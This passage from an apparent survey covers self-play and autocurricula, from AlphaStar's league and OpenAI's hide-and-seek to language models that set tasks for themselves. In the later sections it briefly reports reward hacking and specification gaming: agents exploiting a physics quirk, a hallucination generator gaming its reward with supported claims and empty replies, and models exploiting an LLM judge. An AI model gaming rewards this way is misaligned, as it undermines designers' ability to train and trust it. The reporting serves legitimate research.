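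Vinyals and colleagues also counted strategy cycles, which are trios of agents in which each beats the next at least 70 percent of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter and only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. Most of the checkpoints came from exploiters, which explains part of this gap but not all of it. Nine hundred agents form about 120 million trios, so roughly one trio in 40 was a cycle. Something like 250 checkpoints must have come from main agents, and these form about 2.6 million trios, of which about one in 13,000 was a cycle.

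The league did contain cycles, but it was the exploiters that cycled. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023), a later analysis of 888 AlphaStar policies, agrees with this overall picture. It broke the league's results down into games with two strategies per player, and found that one strategy was usually better whatever the opponent did, but that a significant part was cyclic.

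All this concerns opponents from inside the league. As an outside check, the researchers trained agents to follow 17 particular strategies, such as attacking early with flying units, and kept them out of the league. The main agents beat a growing share of them as training went on. (The caption of the graph has it the wrong way round, but the label on the axis and the text of the paper agree.)

The main exploiters became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as another sign that the main agents were getting more robust. The decline could also reflect the exploiters' limited training time, since each had about a day to get from imitating humans to beating an agent that had been training for weeks. Their failures show that this method could not find a weakness in a day, but a better search might have found one.

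### What AlphaStar's human opponents could not do

AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net did not know what they were playing and were unlikely to meet it again. OpenAI Five's public opponents did know, though most of them played only a few games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's evaluation conditions do not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. They had to stop evaluating the 27-day version early because its anonymity was compromised.

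The first public matches gave players little more opportunity to adapt to a particular agent. In December 2018, an early version beat Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind says it drew agents from the league's equilibrium mixture without replacement, so that players could face a new opponent in each game. Komincz later beat a prototype that had trained for only seven days with the camera view. In DeepMind's announcement of the final version, Komincz said that a professional could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

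Huang, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that, in the games DeepMind published, Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds armed towers near the opponent's base at the start of the game. They add that AlphaStar rarely scouted and so reacted late to surprises.

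Agents favoured the cannon rush early in the first league and later discarded it, and it was one of the 17 strategies in the outside check. But an agent that can beat one program's cannon rush may still lose to a skilled human's. The few defeats in the published games show that the league had left gaps, but we can't infer from them how often a determined opponent could have won.

### What later leagues changed

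Nine of AlphaStar's twelve learning agents were exploiters, so three quarters of the computing power went into agents that nobody intended to use afterwards. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent tried to copy the design with far less computing power, training Zerg players on one map and processing data at a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few types of unit. The exploiters had too little time to catch up after each reset, and this problem got worse as the main agent improved.

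Han and colleagues changed where exploiters start. They trained six more imitation agents, each on human games that featured a particular unit or tactic, and started some exploiters from these. They also introduced exploiters that can continue from an earlier exploiter after a training period instead of returning to the beginning. The earlier exploiter must win between 20 and 50 percent of its games against the main agent. In week-long tests, main agents trained this way did clearly better than those from the copied league, though the league as a whole was only slightly better.

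When the researchers always continued training from the most successful exploiter, several strong exploiters with similar strategies could enter the league in quick succession and disrupt the main agent's training.

Tencent's agent for imitating human play was much weaker than DeepMind's, and staying close to it held the main agent back. Han and colleagues therefore added a penalty for playing too differently from the main agent's own version of about 12 hours earlier, which was updated as the agent improved. This clearly improved the agent further. After 57 days, the program won all 24 games against two players of Master rank, the level below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters.

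Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, found that the exploiters in their own copy of AlphaStar's league became steadily less effective against the main agent. The researchers replaced the exploiters' open-ended search for weaknesses with two directed searches. Some exploiters start from the latest main agent and refine a human strategy with which it often wins, until their next reset. Others start from a policy trained to imitate human play and learn a strategy that the main agent carries out badly. The researchers also trained all agents to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded them for useful scouting.

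They called the new system ROA-Star and compared it with the copied league after ten days of training with the same resources:

| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The win rates cover games against every agent in both leagues. The averages are only 14 points apart, but at least one agent beat the copy in 99% of their games. This shows that the original exploiters had missed serious weaknesses in the copy, which its average win rate did not reveal. It does not show how DeepMind's agent would have fared after its 44 days of training on a much larger scale.

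Huang and colleagues also tested ROA-Star in a way that AlphaStar never was, by inviting three professionals to play 20 games each against it and encouraging them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won a best-of-five match against each player, but its win rate then fell as the players got to know it. It finished at 12–8 against one of them and 10–10 against the other two. If the best-of-five matches were the first games, the two players who finished level won at least 8 of the remaining 15. Huang and colleagues conclude that no player found a strategy that consistently beat ROA-Star, but its win rate might have kept falling over more games.

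Researchers have adapted the league to other games, often in simpler forms. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) uses one exploiter to test the main agent's defence and another to test its attack. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) keeps AlphaStar's three agent types but aims to train exploiters on less data. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone trains against its own checkpoints 75 percent of the time and otherwise against a fixed set of 20 policies. Four of these learned only to fly fast laps and ignore other drones. The fixed policies add variety without training new exploiters, but they can't adapt to the agent's current weaknesses.

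Prioritizing opponents may not be enough to make an agent hard to exploit. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) compared several training methods in a simple fighting game that resembles rock-paper-scissors. They trained five agents with each method, then trained three new opponents to exploit each agent. Agents trained with prioritized fictitious self-play beat those from every other method, but they were not significantly harder to exploit than agents trained with a standard algorithm without opponent selection. Another method beat the standard agents head to head but produced the most exploitable agents. McDonald and colleagues did little tuning and say they can't rank the methods, and with so few agents, a moderate difference could have been missed.

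An agent's training opponents also affect whom it can beat. *Alpha-Kitten* compared ways of training agents for a card game with a large element of luck. The method that included fixed outside players in training produced the agents that were hardest for a random player, a rule-based program and two language models to beat. But these agents ranked 17.7th out of 20 on average against agents from the other training runs. Among the top 20 agents of a larger tournament, 15 percent of trios formed a cycle. Chance probably accounts for some of these cycles, as it may in xiangqi.

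## Hide-and-seek and other curricula that competitors create for each other

AlphaStar's main agents kept meeting new problems because DeepMind's researchers had built exploiters to create those problems. Competition can also create problems that nobody planned. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding and finding. The agents went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy, and the last two surprised the researchers.

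### One side's solution is the other side's problem

In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks, usually ordered from easy to hard, that a designer arranges to help an agent learn. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues coined the word "autocurriculum" for a series of challenges that learning agents create for one another as they adapt.

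An agent alone in a fixed environment eventually runs out of things to learn. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a one-player version of Go, where the goal is to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this puzzle into Go.

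A challenge to a policy can be defined as a change in its value compared with other policies. If player two in a zero-sum game changes strategy in a way that changes player one's best response, player one has something new to learn. Once player one has learned it, player two has a reason to change again.

This also gives agents a reason to try new things. In reinforcement learning, exploring usually means giving up some reward, since an agent has to spend time on actions that look worse than its best known one. In an autocurriculum, an agent can pursue only reward and still end up in unfamiliar situations, because its old behaviour stops earning as much. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

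### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. In each of the other 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. The only other reward signal is a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area, so agents receive no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

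All agents used the same network, which trained through self-play. Its behaviour changed as follows:

| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push ramps up to the forts and jump in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
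| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*; the others are approximate figures from Baker and colleagues.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, because locking the ramps seemed to leave the seekers without any tools. After another 270 million episodes, the seekers learned to get around this with a technique the researchers named box surfing. It relies on a quirk of the simulation that lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so if it stands on a box and grabs it, the box moves too.

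### Escalation and cycling

A simplified payoff table shows why the stages came in this order. It gives the hiders' reward per step and assumes that each strategy either always works or always fails.

| | Fort only | Fort, ramps locked | Fort, ramps and boxes locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers only chase | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Seekers use ramps | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Seekers surf on boxes | −1 | −1 | +1 |

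When seekers only chase, hiders gain no reward by locking the ramps. Once the seekers use ramps, locking the ramps is worth two points per step to the hiders. The rules have not changed, but the seekers' new strategy gives the hiders a different problem to solve.

This sequence is an escalation, in which new skills add to old ones. Hiders in the sixth stage still built forts and locked the ramps, and seekers had to be able to climb a ramp before they could surf. In a cycle, old strategies return. Agents that play rock-paper-scissors keep facing the same three challenges, which Leibo and colleagues call an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail".

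A small change could turn the escalation in the table into a cycle. Suppose that locking the ramps takes time and lowers the hiders' reward by 0.1 per step, and that locking the boxes lowers it by another 0.1. Hiders that lock everything then earn 0.8 whatever the seekers do. Seekers no longer benefit from using ramps or surfing, so they may lose both skills. But against seekers that only chase, hiders earn 1 just by building a fort, so they do better if they stop locking things. Ramps then become useful to the seekers again, and the sequence can start over.

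In the real experiment, teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before locking all the boxes, which may have kept the seekers in practice.

An agent can drop strategies without later returning to old ones. Leibo and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games, rediscovered several standard human sequences of moves and later abandoned some of them for new variations. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) emphasize in *MatrixWorld*'s short survey of the field that a new challenge need not be harder than the previous one. Adapting to it may leave an agent no stronger in general.

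Baker and colleagues identified the stages by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. They found that behaviour changed in a consistent order in three training runs. Their measurements are less direct evidence against cycling than games between early and late versions would be. Vinyals and colleagues used such games to test AlphaStar's main agents for forgetting.

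### Scale and random walls

This progression depended on the training setup as well as the rules of hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues ran experiments that varied the batch size, the amount of experience the network processes in each update. With the standard batch of 64,000 short stretches of play, agents in these experiments needed 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage. Halving the batch barely changed the number of episodes. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, however, agents never reached the fourth stage within the allotted episodes, according to OpenAI's announcement of the results.

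During training, a second network estimated how much reward an agent could still expect. The researchers let this network see the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agent. When they restricted it to what the agent could see, the agents never got past the third stage with the same computing budget.

The number of stages also depended on the arena. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when one hider faced one seeker and there were always seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, only four stages appeared, or two when the games were one-on-one. In some of those games, hiders carried boxes around as shields and never built a fort. Baker and colleagues conclude that randomization helps agents discover tools. However, walls also give hiders something to build against, so these tests can't separate the benefit of variety from that of better building sites.

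A challenge leads to a new skill only if the learner can discover how to meet it. In the simplified table, seekers would gain from surfing as soon as the hiders lock the ramps. But a seeker has to drag a box to a ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and steer it before gaining anything, and a learner with too little experience per update may never find that sequence.

### What the reward predicts

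Baker and colleagues warn that reward is a poor measure of progress in such games, because it may be the same whether both sides are improving or both have stopped. A hider team that stays out of sight for 72 of the 144 scored steps gets a total reward of zero. Two beginners could get that score by dodging clumsy seekers, and so could two experts whose fort holds for half of those steps. Similarly, Sun and colleagues note that predators in an arms race need not catch more prey as they improve, because the prey improve too.

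Reward was not a reliable sign that agents had learned a new skill. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time. Elo ratings against earlier versions would show whether agents were getting stronger, but would not distinguish a new strategy from better execution of an old one.

The reward for hiding and finding stayed the same throughout training. From the reward alone, one could predict that hiders would tend to do what kept them out of sight of the seekers they currently faced. But to predict that hiders would lock ramps, one would also have to know that forts were possible, that seekers had learned to climb into them, and that hiders could move the ramps in time. Predicting that hiders would lock every box would require knowing about a quirk in the physics that the designers had overlooked.

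In one variant of hide-and-seek, seekers earned 3 points for every food pellet they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. This also protected the food, so the reward gave the hiders no reason to prefer a fort.

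In the second variant, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food while they were out of sight. Each time a hider ate a pellet, another appeared somewhere in a central square. When the sides of the square were a fifth as long as those of the arena, hiders learned to build a fort around the entire square. Under the same reward rule, but with sides a quarter as long as the arena's, hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves, presumably because the larger fort was too hard to learn.

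### Skills outside the game

Baker and colleagues tested what the agents had learned by training them further on each of five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Task | Result for agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Better than both |
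| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than agents rewarded for novelty |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents from scratch, but slower to learn |

The advantages on the first three tasks were small. The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that hide-and-seek taught the network useful ways to represent its surroundings, but that its skills were too closely tied to the original game to transfer easily. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to give them the general problem-solving ability of humans and other higher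 animals.

The researchers also tested agents from each of the six stages. On the first task, agents from the last stage did 20 percent better than agents from the first stage, which suggests that their memory had improved. Agents from the first stage were very good at the counting task, but later agents lost the ability. So training could erode an ability that the game no longer rewarded, even while strategies accumulated within the game.

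### Earlier coevolution and its failures

Baker and colleagues place their work in a tradition that includes Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994. Sims evolved the bodies and control systems of simulated creatures that competed one-on-one for a cube. Some creatures pushed their opponent away, and others covered the cube or walked off with it. In several runs, the lead passed back and forth between two species as each evolved a counter to the other's strategy. In another run, one species soon found a good method and the other never evolved an effective counter.

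Methods of this kind are called coevolutionary algorithms. They copy and mutate the more successful individuals instead of adjusting a single network through reinforcement learning, but each individual's fitness depends on its opponents, as a self-play agent's reward does. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) lists four possible outcomes of such a contest, following the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. One side may drive the other extinct, or reach an optimum and so keep the other from reaching one. Both may settle into a local optimum, where no small change helps either. Or they may cycle forever, as happened consistently in early experiments with competing robots.

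A one-sided contest stops learning because selection needs differences in fitness. In Nolfi and Pagliuca's experiments, a predator robot chases a prey robot for up to 1,000 steps. A predator that catches its prey at step 300 scores 0.7 and the prey scores 0.3. If the prey always escapes, every predator scores zero, so selection can't favor those that came close. To keep the contest balanced, they made the prey's top speed slightly higher than the predators', an adjustment that self-play in a symmetric game doesn't need.

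Cycling is harder to detect. Nolfi and Pagliuca distinguish between local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, historical progress, which is improvement against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress, which is improvement against all possible opponents. The agent in the disc game made local progress with every update but no historical progress over a full lap.

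The standard remedy for cycling is an archive of old champions, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced in the 1990s under the name "hall of fame". The algorithm adds the best individual of every generation to the archive and tests new individuals against opponents drawn from it at random. This is close to fictitious play, with evolution in place of exact best responses. Nolfi and Pagliuca compared it with three other methods, running each ten times for 75 billion simulation steps. They then matched the best predators from all the runs against the best prey:

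| Method | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of all champions | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive that discards inferior champions | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive shared by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The Generalist method maintains 80 predators and 80 prey without an archive. It trains copies of ten individuals from each side against ten opponents for 20 generations. It then tests the copies against all 80 opponents, most of which they have not trained against, and keeps only those that outperform the worst existing individuals. This filters out changes that produce only local progress.

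All four methods made long-term progress, but only the Generalist robots improved consistently from each tenth of the run to the next. With the plain archive, the final robots did better against older opponents, but only among opponents from roughly the last four tenths of the run. Drawing opponents at random from a growing archive apparently doesn't protect old skills completely.

The comparison covers a single task, and Nolfi helped devise the Generalist method. The method's champions also had weaknesses. One otherwise effective predator spun in place whenever a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

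### Evolving programs in Core War

In Core War, a 1984 game, computer programs called warriors compete in a shared memory of 8,000 cells. A simulator places them at random positions and runs one instruction from each in turn. Code and data share the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions and make it crash. The last warrior still running wins.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used this game to study an arms race between programs that a language model writes. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use the name for the hypothesis that species must keep evolving just to hold their own against others. The method works as follows:

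1. Start with one warrior.
2. Have the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify programs, and search for one that does well in battles with the earlier champions.
3. Freeze the best program, add it to the champions and return to step 2.

The language model doesn't learn from the battles, so only the programs change. Within each round, the search keeps the best warrior for each combination of number of processes started and amount of memory used. This prevents minor variations on one program from taking over, and the search worked much less well without this rule.

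Warriors earn points for surviving and for outliving others. In a battle between two, 2 points are spread evenly over 80,000 steps, and the warriors still running share each step's portion. If one crashes halfway through, it finishes with 0.5 points and the survivor with 1.5.

The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 attempts at improvement per round. For 96.3 percent of the human warriors, at least one evolved program won or drew. The average evolved program did so against only 27.9 percent, which showed that evolution against a fixed opponent had produced specialists.

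They then ran the method for multiple rounds from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. On average, later champions won or drew against more of them. One of the best programs it discovered beat 80 percent of the human warriors and drew with another 4 percent. The human warriors did not change during the experiment, so this was progress against a fixed outside standard.

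The researchers also varied how many earlier champions each new warrior had to face. Going from one to ten reduced the number of three-warrior cycles by 77 percent. Some of this reduction follows from the objective, since there can be no cycle if every champion beats all its predecessors one-on-one. Champions became more general even when each new warrior faced only the latest champion. But each search started from all the earlier champions and could build on their strategies, so this result is not a clear exception to the usual advice to keep training against old opponents.

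Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, judging by their results against human opponents, although their code did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, such as eyes or wings, through different genetic routes. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. If it kept slowing in the same way, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

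### The limits of arms races

Baker and colleagues thought hide-and-seek in its existing form would probably not go beyond six stages, because the environment allows only so many strategies. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that there is a more general limit. They doubt that arms races alone can sustain compounding innovation, where each innovation creates opportunities for further ones.

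Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that arms races provide opponents of the right strength at every level. But as players of a two-player zero-sum game improve, the strategies still worth playing narrow to a few that beat one another in cycles. The agents then keep meeting the same strategies, and learning stagnates. The researchers conclude that compounding innovation appears to be possible only outside such games.

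The argument depends on games narrowing at the top, as in the spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues. The evidence came mostly from games on very small boards, and Blotto did not narrow at all. Even when a game does narrow, agents may take a very long time to reach the narrow part. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2019 that self-play in Go and chess did seem able to keep generating innovations. Joel Leibo is an author of both papers.

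Core War offers some support for the argument, since the champions' behaviour changed less and less from round to round. But this was partly a result of the method, because each champion joins a larger pool of opponents and so changes the task less than the one before. The second champion to join is one opponent in three, and the tenth is one in eleven.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues look for further sources of novelty in population growth, cooperation and social learning. In Malthusian reinforcement learning, for example, successful groups of agents grow, and the increased competition for limited resources pushes agents out of mediocre solutions. But they concede that existing multi-agent algorithms still fail to produce compounding innovation, so it is unclear whether moving beyond two-player zero-sum games would be enough to produce it.

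## Language models that compete with or set tasks for themselves

In Core War, a language model wrote the competing programs but did not learn from their battles. In other work, much of it from 2025 and 2026, researchers have trained language models through contests the models take part in themselves. In language-game self-play, copies of a model play zero-sum games whose moves are written text. In proposer-solver training, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and both learn from the results. The aim is usually to make the models better at mathematics, coding and other reasoning without people having to write the practice problems.

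### Zero-sum language games

In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. On each turn, the model receives the state of the game, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. One network plays both sides, and an instruction tells it which side it is on. The game program determines the result. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, and both get 0 for a draw. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network using both players' turns.

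One side may have an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe, so training could reward poor reasoning that happened to come from that side. The researchers therefore keep a running average of the results for each side in each game and subtract it from the reward. If the first player averages +0.3, a win for that player counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and the average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44 to 40 percent.

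The main experiment measured how much practice at games improved performance on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, the researchers trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
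| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first two are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. They gained about ten points, while the other two, which had already had such training, gained two points or less. Part of the base models' gain may therefore come from learning to use abilities they already had. Imitation alone produced more than half of the gain in both base models, but self-play did better than imitation in all four models.

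As in other self-play, the win rate during training was a poor measure of progress. Both at the start of training and near the end, Qwen3-4B-Base won between 50 and 53 percent of its games against the version of itself from 16 updates earlier. When the researchers trained it against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent. They interpret this as exploitation of a static opponent, but general improvement would produce the same rise. Benchmark scores are better evidence, and they improved less with fixed opponents than with self-play.

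### One round of Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model as both proposer and solver. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing. If the output is missing, a round goes as follows:

1. As proposer, the model receives some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. It writes a program and an input.
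2. Python runs the program. If it fails, the proposer gets a penalty of 1. If it works, its output becomes the correct answer.
3. As solver, the model receives the program and the input and predicts the output several times.
4. Python compares each prediction with the correct answer. A correct prediction earns 1, and a wrong one in the right format costs 0.5.
5. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of correct predictions. It earns 1 − s, or nothing if the solver was always right or always wrong.
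6. Reinforcement learning updates the network for both roles, and the next round begins.

The researchers applied this method to coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Average scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. The 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it practised only on coding tasks. The method also beat earlier models that had practised on tens of thousands of human-written problems, but by only 1.8 points on average.

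### How a task loses its value

Proposers usually get the highest reward for tasks of intermediate difficulty, because many training algorithms for language models compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that did better than average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none is better than average, so there is nothing to reinforce.

A simple reward with this property is s(1 − s), which peaks at s = 1/2 and which AlphaStar used to choose opponents of similar strength. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a different formula that also peaks at 1/2. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives it as 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that produce its most common answer.

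| s (p for R-Zero) | s(1 − s) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely solves, although they describe the reward as highest for moderately difficult tasks. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times.

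Under all three formulas, the value of a task depends on the solver. Suppose the solver succeeds at task A half the time and at task B one time in ten. With the reward s(1 − s), the proposer gets 0.25 for A and 0.09 for B. After some training, the solver succeeds at A nine times in ten and at B half the time, so the proposer gets 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B. The tasks have not changed, but the proposer now has a reason to write more like B and fewer like A.

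As the solver's success rate at B rises from 0.1 to 0.5, both sides' rewards increase, so the game is not zero-sum. Their rewards move in opposite directions only once the solver succeeds more than half the time.

### What the verifier keeps fixed

Python is the verifier, the part of the system that checks answers. It does not learn, so it stays the same while the tasks and the solver change during training. If a program returns 7 for some input, 7 is the correct answer in every round, regardless of the solver. By contrast, a strategy that beats one opponent may lose to the next.

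However, the verifier doesn't determine which tasks are worth practising, because it accepts correct answers to trivial and hard tasks alike. It also doesn't check the reasoning behind an answer. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with their method occasionally wrote reasoning they found concerning.

In *PopuLoRA* (2026), Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues found that Absolute Zero's design can drift towards trivial tasks. They trained a single model as both proposer and solver for 200 updates, and it came to solve nearly every task it proposed. Its programs became simpler by every measure they tracked, including length and number of variables. By update 100, some programs only multiplied a number by three.

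This result looks odd because the proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always solves. Creus Castanyer and colleagues explain that the same network proposes and solves the tasks, and can settle on programs that it reliably writes correctly and solves. The penalties may encourage this. An easy program earns 0, while a harder one might earn 0.5 if it runs but loses 1 if it fails, so the harder one is worth attempting only if it runs more than two-thirds of the time.

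### Populations of teachers and students

PopuLoRA replaces the single model with four teachers, which propose tasks, and four students, which solve them. Each teacher or student is a small set of additional weights attached to the same frozen model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The teacher's reward uses the formula from Absolute Zero, but s is the success rate of a separate student. A version of AlphaStar's prioritized matchmaking pairs teachers with students of similar strength. Every ten updates, PopuLoRA replaces the weakest quarter of each group with altered copies or combinations of the strongest members.

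The researchers compared the average member of this population with the single model:

| Benchmark | Single model | Population average |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 17.3 | 27.0 |
| Average of seven mathematics benchmarks | 34.1 | 38.2 |

Each of the eight members had as much training as the single model, so the population had much more in total. But even one teacher and one student with separate weights avoided the drift to trivial tasks and beat the single model on most benchmarks. Separating the two roles therefore seems to matter more than having a large population.

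The students' success rate rose and fell during training as teachers found harder problems and students caught up. The programs also became steadily more complex and varied, which points to escalation, although the swings alone could mean that the population kept returning to earlier strategies. Giving the final students the early teachers' problems would test this more directly. All the experiments used one base model and one verifier, so the results may not carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

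### Training without a verifier

R-Zero's proposer, called the challenger, writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, so they can't be run as code to get the answer. The solver answers each question several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. Training then rewards the solver for giving that answer.

Training the solver on its own majority answer works only if the majority is usually right. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and in ten attempts the solver answers 14 five times, 12 three times and something else twice. The challenger earns the maximum reward because exactly half of the answers agree, and the solver learns to answer 14. The standard of correctness comes from the solver, so it changes as the solver changes. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, criticizes the challenger's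 reward for measuring only how confused the solver is. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several solvers disagree, but this signal also comes from the models in training.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, faced a similar difficulty in training a detector of hallucinations, here meaning claims that a source document does not support. A generator writes such claims and is rewarded more the less often the detector catches them, unless the detector never does. But the generator soon began writing claims that the document did support, because this was an easier way to get the reward. The detector rarely flagged these claims, and training wrongly labelled them as hallucinations.

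The researchers then required each claim to either leave out the known correct answer or mention a name that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator began to refuse to answer or write meaningless replies, which passed the test without being hallucinations. The researchers needed a further penalty to suppress these replies. The system therefore relied on an outside standard, the correct answers in an existing collection of questions.

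A language model acting as a judge can also substitute for a verifier. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model play every participant in conversations such as a negotiation between a buyer and a seller. GPT-5 scored each participant on criteria that included reaching its goal and following social rules. The participants' goals often conflicted, so even successful training could not steadily raise all their scores. The researchers therefore tested progress by having the trained model talk to the original one, and the trained model scored higher. But a GPT-5 model also judged this test, so it may have rewarded the same superficial habits as in training. Jiang and colleagues report reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designers intended.

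A judge that doesn't learn is as fixed as a Python interpreter, but it can make consistent errors, which a model trained against it can learn to exploit.

### Questions that only look different

R-Zero discourages repetition by penalizing the challenger for questions whose wording resembles that of others in the same batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *R-Diverse* that the challenger can avoid this penalty by returning to questions from earlier batches or by writing questions with different wording that require the same skill. For example, asking how many chickens and rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs between them leads to the same two equations as asking how many motorcycles and cars make up 10 vehicles with 28 wheels.

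Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether each new R-Zero question was equivalent to one of the closest earlier questions. The share of repeats rose from 71 to 84 percent during training, even as the penalty for repetition fell. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round of training, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base kept most of its gain, rising from 49.2 to 54.7 and then falling to 53.1.

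Their method, R-Diverse, changes the training in three ways:

- A language model translates each question into a short program that solves it, with names such as "chickens" removed. The penalty compares these programs instead of the wording.
- The challenger also pays a penalty for resembling questions from all earlier rounds.
- Old questions make up 30 percent of the solver's practice, so that it doesn't forget how to answer them.

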